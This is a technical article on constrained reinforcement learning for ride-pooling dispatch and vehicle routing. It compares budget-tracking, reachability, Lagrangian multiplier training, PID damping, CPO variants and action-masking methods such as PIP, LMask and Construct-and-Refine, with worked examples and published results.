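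Castellano and colleagues then calculate the smallest remaining budget that makes each action safe. It equals the damage from the action plus the further damage under the best continuation, in the worst outcome that has any chance of occurring. A policy keeps the limit with certainty if it never takes an action that needs more than the remaining budget. Suppose each minute of delay counts as one unit of damage, and collecting another rider, D, usually delays A by 2 minutes but can take 4. If the vehicle can then drive straight to A's destination, adding D needs 4 minutes of slack. A has only 3, so the policy must refuse D, even though the usual delay would fit.

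*Sauté RL* offers a way to train such policies with ordinary algorithms. At each step the method updates the remaining budget z to

(z − cost of this step)/γ

and gives the result to the policy as part of the state. In theory, the policy incurs an infinite penalty once z falls below zero. A policy that still achieves a finite expected cost must therefore keep within the budget with probability one.

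In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a finite penalty n, so a large enough gain can again outweigh it. In the double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. Raising it further to 10,000 and 100,000 produced more such runs, which they attribute to numerical problems in training, although the differences were small. When they removed the remaining budget from the state, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Removing it mattered less in a simpler task where every run began near the same position.

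Passengers have different allowed detours, so a dispatch policy would have to work with many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 and another only on a budget of 60, then tested both on budgets of 40 and 80. The policies trained on random budgets complied better. However, the method handles only one constraint, and each additional constraint would add a slack to the state. A car with four passengers would need four slacks, and a fleet of 30 such cars would need 120.

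### From which states can the limit hold?

Slack alone doesn't identify dead ends. Suppose an electric taxi with 12 kilometres of range accepts an 8-kilometre trip that ends 6 kilometres from the nearest charger. It arrives with 4 kilometres of range and has broken no limit, but it can't reach the charger. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a state temporarily safe if it breaks no limit now, and persistently safe if the limit also holds at every later step.

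Reachability methods look for the largest feasible set, which is all the states from which at least one policy can keep the limit for ever. In the simple taxi example, a state is in this set if the range is at least the distance to the nearest charger. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this set from the states from which a particular policy keeps the limit, which are always a subset of it and may be fewer. A taxi with 7 kilometres of range that is 6 kilometres from a charger is in the largest set, but it leaves the set if the policy sends it on a 3-kilometre trip directly away from the charger.

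*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* measures safety by the worst violation on the path ahead, and a policy is safe from a state if that value does not exceed the limit. Ganai and colleagues identify two weaknesses. The method assumes that the policy and its surroundings are deterministic, and outside the feasible set it gives little reason to reduce violations smaller than the worst one. If one passenger is already certain to arrive 10 minutes late, making three others 9 minutes late doesn't change the worst violation.

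Ganai and colleagues instead estimate the probability φ that a policy will break the limit at some point after the current state. If the limit is already broken, φ is 1. Otherwise, φ is the average of its values in the possible next states. If accepting C leads with probability 0.9 to a state where φ is 0 and with probability 0.1 to one where φ is 0.2, accepting C carries a 2 per cent risk of breaking the limit. For states outside the feasible set, their method minimises total future cost, so it counts all four late passengers.

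Requiring φ to be exactly zero may leave no usable states. If every road has some small chance of a closure longer than A's slack, no vehicle carrying A is in a feasible state, so the problem has no solution with a zero budget. The operator must then assume a maximum delay or accept a small probability of violation. Even when a feasible set exists, it can be hard to find, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes obtaining the largest one as the main challenge in this kind of optimisation. If a learned estimate of the set includes a dead end, the policy may enter that dead end.

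### What testing can establish

When nobody can prove that a policy keeps a limit, the operator can test it. If the true violation rate is p and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n trips is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a test of 10,000 trips finds no violations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate per trip is about 0.03 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no violations would be below 5 per cent. In general, the bound after n trips without a violation is roughly 3/n.

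| Independent trips with no violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate, with 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies in one pendulum task as safe with probability one because all 100 simulated runs of each policy stayed within the budget. A policy that breaks the limit in 2 per cent of runs would pass this test about 13 per cent of the time.

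The 3/n rule applies only when the test finds no violations. For estimates during training, Mestres and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average over independent episodes whatever the outcomes. With 10,000 episodes, each scored 0 or 1, their version leaves a margin of about 2.7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, about 90 times the 3/n bound for the same number of episodes.

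Trips in the same city are rarely independent, because one traffic jam can delay thousands of passengers. Ten thousand trips from one quiet day give little information about a day with a jam. If violations come mainly from such days, the operator should count days instead of trips. After thirty days without a violation, the upper bound on the share of days with a violation is about 9.5 per cent.

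The mix of trips also matters. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 test trips were at peak, the upper bound for peak trips is 0.15 per cent, five times the overall figure. For the policy that breaks 5 per cent of peak caps, a test of 60 independent peak trips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation, but a test with only off-peak trips would include none, however long it ran.

Testing several policies and choosing one that passes weakens the result further. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.03 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 10,000-trip test. If a team tests 20 such policies on separate sets of trips, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The team should retest its chosen policy on new trips before relying on the bound.

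## Why training with multipliers leaves violations

Lagrangian training, the usual way to search for a policy that meets a CMDP's budget, adjusts the multiplier, λ, after each round. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises while cost exceeds the budget and can fall once the policy is cautious. But λ reflects how earlier versions of the policy behaved, so it can be wrong for the current one.

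### Six rounds of training

Lagrangian training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of trips.
2. Measure the cost, for example the number of broken detour caps.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (cost − budget)), where the step size η sets how fast the price moves.
4. Update the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.

The last step usually moves the policy only part of the way towards the best policy for the new multiplier, λ. PPO-Lagrangian, a popular version, uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in one update. It scores each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. An action's advantage is the total reward or cost expected after taking it, minus the policy's average total from the same state.

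In this example, the platform with 100,000 trips a day has a budget of 1,000 broken caps, each round simulates one day, and breaking a cap earns $5 on average. The multiplier starts at $4. It rises by $1 for every 1,000 violations above the budget and falls by $1 for every 1,000 below it. Each policy update removes 1,000 violations for every dollar the multiplier is above $5 and adds 1,000 for every dollar it is below $5.

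| Round | Violations measured | New multiplier | Violations under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 dollars | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6 dollars | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 dollars | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 dollars | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 dollars | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 4 dollars | 2,000 |

In round 1, violations are at twice the budget, but raising the multiplier only makes them break even, so their number doesn't fall. In round 2, they fall to the budget. Because there is no excess in round 3, the multiplier stays at 6 dollars. That is still more than a violation earns, so the policy keeps refusing passengers until it has no violations. The multiplier then falls until violations are profitable again, and after six rounds training is back where it started.

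This cycle never ends because nothing in the example damps it. In real training the swings may die out, depending on how reward and cost curve as the policy changes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the multiplier to an integral controller, which reacts to the sum of past errors. In one of its experiments, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The paper also notes that convergence proofs have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many policies that exceed the budget before the multiplier takes full effect.

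### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the price. One is proportional to the current excess, and the other responds to how fast the number of violations is changing. Together with the sum of past errors, these make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering tool. Suppose the price in the example also includes a surcharge of 50 cents for every 1,000 violations by which the latest batch exceeds the budget, and a discount at the same rate when it falls short. Violations then go from 2,000 to 1,500, 750, 625, about 940 and about 1,160, and continue to settle towards 1,000.

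A benchmark using OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, compared several algorithms on four simulated control tasks, none of them dispatch, with ten million training steps and five random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian earned high rewards, but its costs fluctuated widely and had the largest extremes. PID control reduced the extremes markedly. Adding the remaining budget to the state, as in *Sauté RL*, also reduced them and kept costs below the limit more often. The comparison excludes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may hide some of the worst violations.

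PID control doesn't always prevent violations. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on eight simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its average cost exceeded the limit in five. They attribute its oscillation in complex tasks to controller settings that over-correct when the policy responds unevenly to the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a method that estimates and compensates for disturbances acting on cost, but its tests were also in simulation.

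*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy. For a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier is zero when cost is below the budget and the maximum allowed when cost is above it, so a tiny change in cost around the budget can flip the multiplier from one extreme to the other. The paper's method makes the multiplier change continuously and can raise it before a violation occurs. It adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to runs with high penalised returns, and makes the multiplier positive when the sum exceeds the budget. If every day on the platform had the same number of violations, the two averages would be equal, and the multiplier would become positive at 500 violations a day instead of 1,000. On HASARD, a set of simulated first-person tasks, the method met the average-cost budget and earned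 more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings.

All of these methods use the same multiplier in every state, although breaking a cap may raise the policy's reward far more at peak than at night. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Using a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it can set the multiplier too high in safe states that resemble dangerous ones, so the method adds a term that responds to violations immediately.

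### Averaging over training

Many guarantees for Lagrangian training concern the average of all the policies it produces. In the worked example, that average meets the budget exactly:

(2,000 + 2,000 + 1,000 + 0 + 0 + 1,000) / 6 = 1,000

To use such a guarantee, the operator would have to keep all six policies and pick one at random each day. Even then, a third of days would have 2,000 violations. In practice, operators deploy the final policy. If training stops after round 1 or round 6, that policy breaks 2,000 caps a day. Averaging the weights of the six neural networks doesn't solve the problem, because the averaged network may not behave like the average of the six.

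A guarantee for the final policy requires last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policies themselves approach the best reward and stop exceeding the budget. An operator can then stop late in training and use the latest policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves this convergence for a modified Lagrangian method.

The measure of violations during training matters too. Weak violation adds up cost minus budget over all rounds, so rounds below the budget cancel rounds above it. Strong violation, which Stradi and colleagues use, adds up only the excesses:

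strong violation = Σ max(0, cost in round t − budget)

After 600 rounds of the example, weak violation is zero and strong violation is 200,000. The strong measure suits detour caps better, because a day without pooling does not undo the delay for passengers who arrived late the day before.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves bounds on strong violation for an algorithm called FlexDOME. The algorithm trains against a stricter budget than the real one and narrows the gap as it gathers data. It also rewards randomness in the policy and penalises large multipliers, which damps the oscillation. With high probability, total strong violation grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes, so it stays nearly constant as training continues. With suitable settings and enough episodes, the current policy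 has no expected violation, and its reward is within a chosen distance of the best.

The table compares how fast three methods' bounds on strong violation grow over T episodes. The third column shows how many times longer training must run to halve the bound on average violation per episode, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Growth of strong violation | Training needed to halve the average | Covers the final policy |
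|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues | T^0.5 | 4 times | No |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | T^0.93 | about 20,000 times | Yes |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | 2 times | Yes |

FlexDOME gives up reward to achieve this, since halving the bound on its average reward shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, probabilities that don't change during training, and Slater's condition, which rules out a zero budget. "No violation" means that a policy's expected cost stays within the budget, not that every trip does.

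Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME in experiments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. FlexDOME stayed close to zero violation while the other methods oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical margin was too cautious, so the results don't show how the algorithm performs with the margin the proof requires.

### When the budget is zero

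The natural budget for a hard limit is zero, but measured cost is never negative, so with that budget the multiplier can never fall. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that this makes results very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. A multiplier that starts too low permits violations, while one that starts or becomes too high keeps the policy overly cautious.

Suppose sudden road closures make 50 passengers a day late whatever the policy does. With the step size from the worked example, the multiplier rises by 5 cents a round. After 8,000 rounds it reaches 400 dollars, above which the policy refuses rider C. After 160,000 rounds it reaches 8,000 dollars, above which the policy refuses even riders with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a violation. These refusals don't prevent the 50 late arrivals, so the multiplier keeps rising. Capping the multiplier would stop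 this, but once it reaches the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty.

Wagner and colleagues tested eleven algorithms with a cost limit of zero, including their own, which has that limit by design. The table shows some of their results for a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which, like PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy.

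| Algorithm | Average reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 79% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | −1.5 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 88% |

The safer algorithms achieved almost nothing in the task, and even the safest had a violation in about one episode in eight. Relaxing the limit to 15 did not solve this. On easier tasks, the existing algorithms used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward.

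### Constrained Policy Optimization and its successors

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to keep every policy within the budget during training, instead of waiting for a multiplier to adjust. Each update searches the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one, for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget.

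CPO has to estimate the new policy's cost from data the old policy collected, so it averages over the states the old policy reached, whereas the exact formula uses the states the new one will reach. If an update sends more cars to a congested district, the old data may contain few trips from there. *CSPO* notes that multiplier methods build on the same kind of problem. CPO then replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations and estimates their slopes from samples.

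A bound limits the damage from using the old states. If the update solves its problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured as an average statistical distance, and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. A smaller δ tightens it but slows training.

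When no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. In a two-state example from Wagner and colleagues, one choice leads to a second state, where one action earns a reward and another may incur a cost. CPO lowers cost by avoiding the second state, so it never learns to go there and take the safe, rewarding action. A dispatch policy could similarly learn to avoid pooling instead of learning a better order of drop-offs.

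In 2020, Stooke and colleagues cited a comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better. Researchers have since tried to keep CPO's stability while making it less conservative. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduced C-TRPO, which changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. In theory this keeps the policy within the budget throughout training, but C-TRPO was the most conservative method in Wagner and colleagues' test with a limit of zero.

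Each SB-TRPO update targets only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in finite problems where zero cost is achievable. The practical version relies on estimated gradients and has a weaker guarantee. They recommend pairing it with safeguards at deployment.

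Sun and colleagues let an update exceed the cost limit but penalize the excess, so the update problem always has a solution, even when the starting policy is far over the limit. Their method met the limit on average in six of eight tasks, and its reward in a simulated swimming task was 147, compared with 39 for CPO. It failed in two tasks where a robot had to reach goals among obstacles, and in one of these all five algorithms tested exceeded the limit. Costs also varied widely between runs, even when the average was within the limit. In one task the method's mean cost was 13.7, with a standard deviation of 23.

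### Late and shared blame in dispatch

In dispatch, unlike in most of these control tasks, a violation can result from several decisions made well before it appears. Suppose adding B to A's vehicle has used 7 of A's 10 minutes of slack, and another vehicle that could have served C has just left to collect D. The dispatcher then adds C to A's vehicle, and A arrives 3 minutes late. All three assignments contributed, including D's to a different vehicle, but the violation appears only when A gets out. By then the dispatcher has made many other assignments, so it is hard to determine during training which ones to discourage.

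An operator can shorten the delay by applying the penalty as soon as A's planned route exceeds the cap. This immediately ties the penalty to C's assignment, but not to B's or D's, and it misses violations that traffic causes later.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a label shows that a run broke a limit but not when or why. The method learns to predict the probability that the limit still holds after each step, and attributes the violation mainly to the steps where this probability falls most. Suppose the predicted probability that A arrives within the cap is 0.99 before B joins, 0.90 afterwards and 0.09 once C joins. B's assignment multiplies the probability by about 0.91, and C's multiplies it by 0.10. If the cost of each assignment is the negative logarithm of its factor, B's is about 0.1 and C's is about 2.3.

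TraCeS attributes little of a violation to steps that are also common in runs without violations. That could be a weakness in pooling, where using up most of a passenger's slack is usually harmless but leaves no room for the next request. Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks but not on a fleet, where it would also have to estimate how much each vehicle contributed to a violation.

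A fairly good policy also produces few violations to learn from. If one trip in 10,000 breaks its cap, about 90 per cent of 1,000-trip batches contain no violation, and with a positive budget each of these batches lowers the multiplier. Measuring this rate to within about 10 per cent takes roughly a million independent trips, but the policy changes after every round. In the hardest tasks Wagner and colleagues tested, violations remained even with methods designed to stay within the limit, and they attribute some of these to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients.

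### A multiplier for late matches and pickups

*RAST-MoE-RL* applies a multiplier to ride-hailing in San Francisco, using trip records from 2019, when the city had about 170,000 completed trips a day. At each step the policy decides, for each zone of the city, whether to match waiting passengers now or hold them for a better match. The reward subtracts the added waiting time and a further term

λ × (g − 5%)

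where g is the share of matches or pickups that are late. After each step, λ rises if g is above 5 per cent and falls if it is below.

The experiments compared this adaptive reward with fixed weights on the two kinds of waiting.

| Weight on matching wait : pickup wait | Average matching wait | Average pickup wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 2,236 s | 456 s |
| 1:1 | 283 s | 508 s |
| 4:1 | 257 s | 536 s |
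| 8:1 | 0 s | 1,746 s |
| Adaptive | 181 s | 524 s |

The adaptive reward gave the shortest total wait and avoided the extremes of holding passengers for more than half an hour or matching them immediately to distant drivers. The paper describes the waits for a match and for pickup as both consistently lower than with fixed weights, but four of the seven fixed ratios tested gave shorter pickup waits. The adaptive reward also adjusts the weight on pickup waits as congestion changes, so the multiplier may not account for the whole improvement.

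In the only training run the paper plots, the multiplier rose from near zero and settled in a narrow band. According to the paper's analysis, it should settle if the step size is below 2/|a|, where a is the change in the late share per unit of λ. If raising λ by 1 eventually lowers the late share by 2 percentage points, the step size must be below 100. This assumes that the policy fully adapts to each value of λ, which the policy in the six-round example did not do. The problem is also easier than enforcing a detour cap, because a 5 per cent tolerance leaves room for the multiplier to fall, late matches and pickups show up sooner than late drop-offs, and there are no pooled passengers whose delays depend on several assignments.

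Even here, the multiplier controls only the average share of late requests per step, and every step counts equally, however many requests it contains. Suppose a night-time step has 10 requests, none matched or picked up late, and a peak step has 1,000, of which 100 are late. The average of 0 and 10 per cent is 5 per cent, so with a 5 per cent tolerance the multiplier ends where it began, although 9.9 per cent of all requests were late. Training with tolerances of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 per cent gave similar average waits, but the paper's comparison of these settings doesn't include the share of requests that were late.

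## Blocking forbidden actions while a route is built

Constrained training makes forbidden actions less likely, but usually leaves some chance that the policy will choose one. A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so it needs no penalty or allowance for violations. For example, DiDi's matching system discards ineligible pairs before the GenMatch network runs. Masks work well when the dispatcher can tell, at the moment of choice, which actions will break a limit. This is easy for seat limits, but for deadlines it can require checking every possible way to continue the route.

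### Setting a probability to zero

A route-building network gives each possible next stop j a score uⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(stop j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ)

The mask adds −∞ to the score of each forbidden stop. Because exp(−∞) is zero, the stop's probability is zero however high its original score, which is not true of a penalised stop. Suppose three stops have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the mask forbids the first stop, the other two rise to 73 and 27 per cent. Jacobsen and colleagues sample stops from these probabilities during training and take the most probable stop in use, so neither procedure can select a masked stop.

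Masks suit choices from a list, such as the next stop. Jacobsen and colleagues' policy chooses when to visit a charger but not how long to stay, so every charging visit has a fixed length. For quantities such as charging power, a common alternative is to use an optimiser to project the policy's choice onto the allowed values.

For seats, the mask blocks a stop if the party waiting there would not fit in the vehicle. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines an exact mask as one that allows a next stop if and only if at least one way of completing the route from there satisfies every limit. For seats, checking only the next stop gives the same answer as checking every continuation, because a full vehicle can always free a seat by dropping someone off, so a pickup that fits now never forces an overload later.

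This holds only for the seat limit alone. A full car that has to drop someone off before its next pickup may reach that pickup after the time window has closed.

### The mask of an electric dial-a-ride solver

Jacobsen and colleagues' mask covers most of the limits in their problem. The table compares the mask's rules with the problem's formal statement, which also sets a maximum ride time for each passenger.

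| Limit | What the mask blocks | How far ahead it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of stops | Stops already served, and drop-offs before their pickups | Next stop |
| Seats | Stops that would take the load above capacity or below zero | Next stop |
| Time windows | Stops where service would start after the window closes | Next stop |
| Battery | Stops that would leave too little charge to continue to a charger or the depot | Next stop and the one after |
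| Operating rules | The depot and chargers while passengers are on board, and chargers directly after the depot or another charger | Next stop |
| Fleet size | Everything except the depot once the last vehicle has returned | Next stop |
| Maximum ride time | Nothing | Not checked |

The mask has no rule for maximum ride time, so only the drop-off windows limit how long a passenger stays on board. In the larger tests, each pickup has a 15-minute window, and the drop-off window is the same window shifted later by the direct travel time. A passenger collected as the pickup window opens can arrive up to 15 minutes later than on a direct ride. This protects passengers on short trips less than a 50 per cent detour cap would. On a 10-minute trip, the windows allow 25 minutes on board, while the cap would allow 15. On a 40-minute trip, the windows allow 55 minutes, which is within the cap's limit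 of 60.

Training can't fully make up for the missing rule. The state doesn't record when each passenger boarded, so the policy can't calculate anyone's remaining slack.

A useful ride-time rule must block detours that would leave too little time to drop off a passenger within the maximum ride time. Blocking the drop-off after that limit has passed would only keep the late passenger in the vehicle.

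The time-window rule has the same difficulty. In tests with 100 requests, average lateness was zero when vehicles carried one passenger at a time, but 7 to 31 seconds per request when they could carry two or three. If the mask blocked every late drop-off, there would be no lateness. Late passengers would instead be stuck in the vehicle, which may not visit a charger or the depot while they are on board. An exception for late drop-offs would explain the figures, but the published rules don't include one.

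The battery rule looks further ahead and prevents the dead end described earlier, in which a taxi with 12 kilometres of range accepts an 8-kilometre trip ending 6 kilometres from a charger. The mask blocks that trip because completing it and reaching the charger would take 14 kilometres of range. But the mask can still allow a dead end when two rules interact. Suppose the same taxi considers a pickup 3 kilometres away, with a charger 2 kilometres beyond it. The mask allows the pickup because the taxi could then reach that charger with 7 kilometres of range left. The passenger's destination, however, is 8 kilometres from the pickup and 6 from the nearest charger. The taxi has 9 kilometres of range when the passenger boards, so the mask blocks the drop-off, which again requires 14. It also blocks trips to the nearby charger and the depot while the passenger is on board.

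### Two passengers and no valid next stop

Time limits can create a dead end even without such a clash between rules. Suppose riders A and B are both in the vehicle at 8:20. A boarded at 8:00 and may stay on board for 30 minutes. B has just boarded and may stay for ten, so both must get out by 8:30. A's destination is five minutes to the west, and B's is five minutes to the east.

| First drop-off | A arrives | B arrives | Outcome |
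|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8:25 | 8:35 | B is 5 minutes late |
| B | 8:35 | 8:25 | A is 5 minutes late |

A mask that checks only the next stop allows the vehicle to go to either destination first, because it can reach either one by 8:25. But the passenger it drops off second will be late.

By 8:20 no mask can prevent a violation, because the vehicle has already collected B. At 8:17, with B three minutes away, the mask allowed the pickup because the vehicle could reach B within the pickup window. To reject it, the mask would have had to try both orders of drop-off. A dispatcher that inserts B into a complete planned route would have found the problem by comparing arrival times with stored deadlines, but a policy that builds the route one stop at a time has no complete plan to check.

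### Why exact masks are hard to compute

Checking every possible order of stops is easy for a car with four riders. If all four are on board, they can be dropped off in 24 orders. If all four are still waiting, their pickups and drop-offs can be arranged in 2,520 orders. A pooling operator could therefore compute an exact mask for one car, provided that travel times are known and no new requests arrive. But ten drop-offs can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, and delivery routes can have 50 or 100 stops.

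Researchers often study this difficulty in the travelling-salesman problem with time windows. One vehicle must take the shortest route that visits every stop exactly once, each before its window closes. If it arrives early, it waits. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, give an example with four stops, numbered 0 to 3. The vehicle has travelled from stop 0 to stop 1 and can reach either stop 2 or stop 3 next in time. The window at stop 2 closes at time 4 and the one at stop 3 at time 6. If the vehicle goes to stop 3 first, it can't reach stop 2 in time, but if it goes to stop 2 first, it can reach both in time.

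An exact mask would solve this problem without any search, because the vehicle could take any allowed stop at each step and always end up with a valid route. If the mask blocked every stop at the start, no valid route would exist. Computing exact masks is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a valid route exists, which is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, many of which researchers believe have none. Individual cases can still be easy, for example when the windows are wide.

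Using several vehicles also makes the problem easier. Bi and colleagues point out that if one delivery vehicle can't reach a stop in time, another can leave the depot at the start of the day and serve it. This doesn't help a passenger who is already in the first vehicle.

### Looking one stop further

Bi and colleagues' method, Proactive Infeasibility Prevention (PIP), replaces the exact mask with a cheaper check. For each possible next stop, it

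1. calculates when the vehicle would arrive there;
2. checks whether the vehicle could then drive directly to each remaining stop before its window closes;
3. blocks the stop if any of the remaining ones would be out of reach.

In the four-stop example, PIP blocks stop 3 because stop 2 would then be out of reach. As long as the direct drive is always the quickest, PIP never blocks a stop that an exact mask would allow. But it can allow a stop that leads to a dead end. For example, PIP allows the vehicle to collect B at 8:17 because the vehicle could reach A's destination from there by 8:25, and also B's. It doesn't check whether the vehicle can reach both in time.

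PIP therefore also penalises violations during training. The reward subtracts the total lateness, multiplied by a fixed weight, and the number of late stops. A variant called PIP-D trains a second network to predict the mask instead of calculating it at every training step. This made training 5.8 times faster on routes with 100 stops.

The tests used 10,000 problems for each combination of route length and difficulty. For each problem, the policy built eight routes from rotated and mirrored versions of the map. The table shows how the share of routes with a missed window changed as a PIP-trained policy looked further ahead. The times are for all 10,000 problems on one graphics processor.

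| Extra stops checked | Invalid routes, medium difficulty, 50 stops | Time | Invalid routes, hard, 100 stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 13 s | 100% | 21 s |
| One | 4.5% | 15 s | 31.5% | 48 s |
| Two | 2.9% | 4.2 min | 26.9% | 35 min |

Checking one stop further ahead prevented most violations and added little computing time. On the hard problems, checking a second stop took about 44 times as long and removed only about a seventh of the remaining invalid routes.

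A planner can discard invalid routes before any vehicle leaves, so the share of problems for which all eight routes fail also matters. On the hard 100-stop problems, that share was 16.3 per cent for PIP and 6.5 per cent for PIP-D. Counting only the problems where PIP found a valid route, its best route was on average 0.37 per cent longer than the one from LKH-3, a leading conventional solver.

LKH-3 failed on only 0.07 per cent of these problems, but it took 1.4 days to process them all. When Bi and colleagues limited it to 0.9 seconds per problem, about what PIP needs without parallel processing, it failed on 97 per cent. On the easy and medium problems, LKH-3 always found a valid route within similar time limits, and its routes were shorter than PIP's. PIP's advantage is greatest when windows are tight and the operator needs an answer quickly.

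### Going back after a dead end

LMask lets the policy undo its choices. At each step, it keeps a list of next stops not yet ruled out, starting with those that pass PIP's check. The policy chooses from this list. If the list is empty, LMask goes back one step, removes the stop it just tried from that step's list, and lets the policy choose again. The method is called lazy masking because it computes the mask only as far as needed.

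In the example of A and B, LMask could try B's pickup, find that neither drop-off order works, return to the decision at 8:17 and try taking A home first. It can do this only while the route is still a plan, because the pickup can't be undone once B is in the vehicle.

Li and colleagues prove that, if a valid route exists and the number of backward steps is unlimited, every route LMask produces is valid. Every valid route also has some chance of being chosen. The proof doesn't limit the search time, which could be extremely long in the worst case because the underlying problem is NP-hard. In practice, LMask limits the number of backward steps. When it reaches that limit and the list is empty, it allows every unvisited stop again so that it can finish the route, even if some stops are late. Training uses a low limit to save time and penalises the resulting violations.

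On the hard 100-stop problems in Li and colleagues' tests, none of LMask's routes missed a time window, compared with 31.7 per cent of PIP's. LMask took 18 seconds for the whole set and PIP took 28. LMask's routes were closer in length to those of PyVRP, a conventional solver, with an average gap of 0.21 per cent, compared with 0.37 per cent for PIP.

Backtracking also used computing time more efficiently than looking further ahead. An extra 100 backward steps added about 2 seconds to the run, whereas extending PIP's check by one stop increased its running time roughly tenfold and prevented few further violations. But backtracking needs a good policy to guide it. Li and colleagues also tried backtracking with two simple random rules, and these solved almost none of the hard problems.

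LMask still produced some invalid routes on a related problem, in which a cargo ship must be light enough to enter each port it visits. On the hardest version with 100 ports, 0.8 per cent of LMask's routes broke a limit, and it found no valid route for 0.26 per cent of instances. PIP's figures were 29.3 and 21.7 per cent.

### Repairing a finished route

Several of PIP's developers later took a different approach. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, present Construct-and-Refine (CaR), which accepts that some routes will be invalid at first and then repairs them. It uses two policies:

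1. A construction policy builds several different routes, some of which may miss time windows.
2. A repair policy changes the most promising ones over a small number of steps. In one version, each step cuts up to four links in the route and reconnects the pieces. In another, it removes stops and reinserts them elsewhere.
3. CaR keeps the best valid route it has found.

The construction and repair policies train together. When a repair improves a route, the construction policy learns to imitate the repaired version. It also earns a bonus for producing varied routes, which gives the repair policy different starting points. When a finished PIP policy was paired with a repair policy trained separately, they found no valid route for 2.59 per cent of hard 50-stop problems, barely better than the 2.67 per cent for PIP alone. With joint training, the policies found a valid route for every problem.

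The table compares the methods on hard problems with 50 stops. The extra length is relative to LKH-3, except for LMask, where it is relative to PyVRP. The papers used different graphics processors, so small differences in time mean little.

| Method | Problems with no valid route | Extra length | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 2.67% | 0.18% | 15 s |
| LMask | 0.00% | 0.10% | 6 s |
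| CaR with 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 0.005% | 52 s |
| LKH-3 | 0.12% | reference | 7 h |

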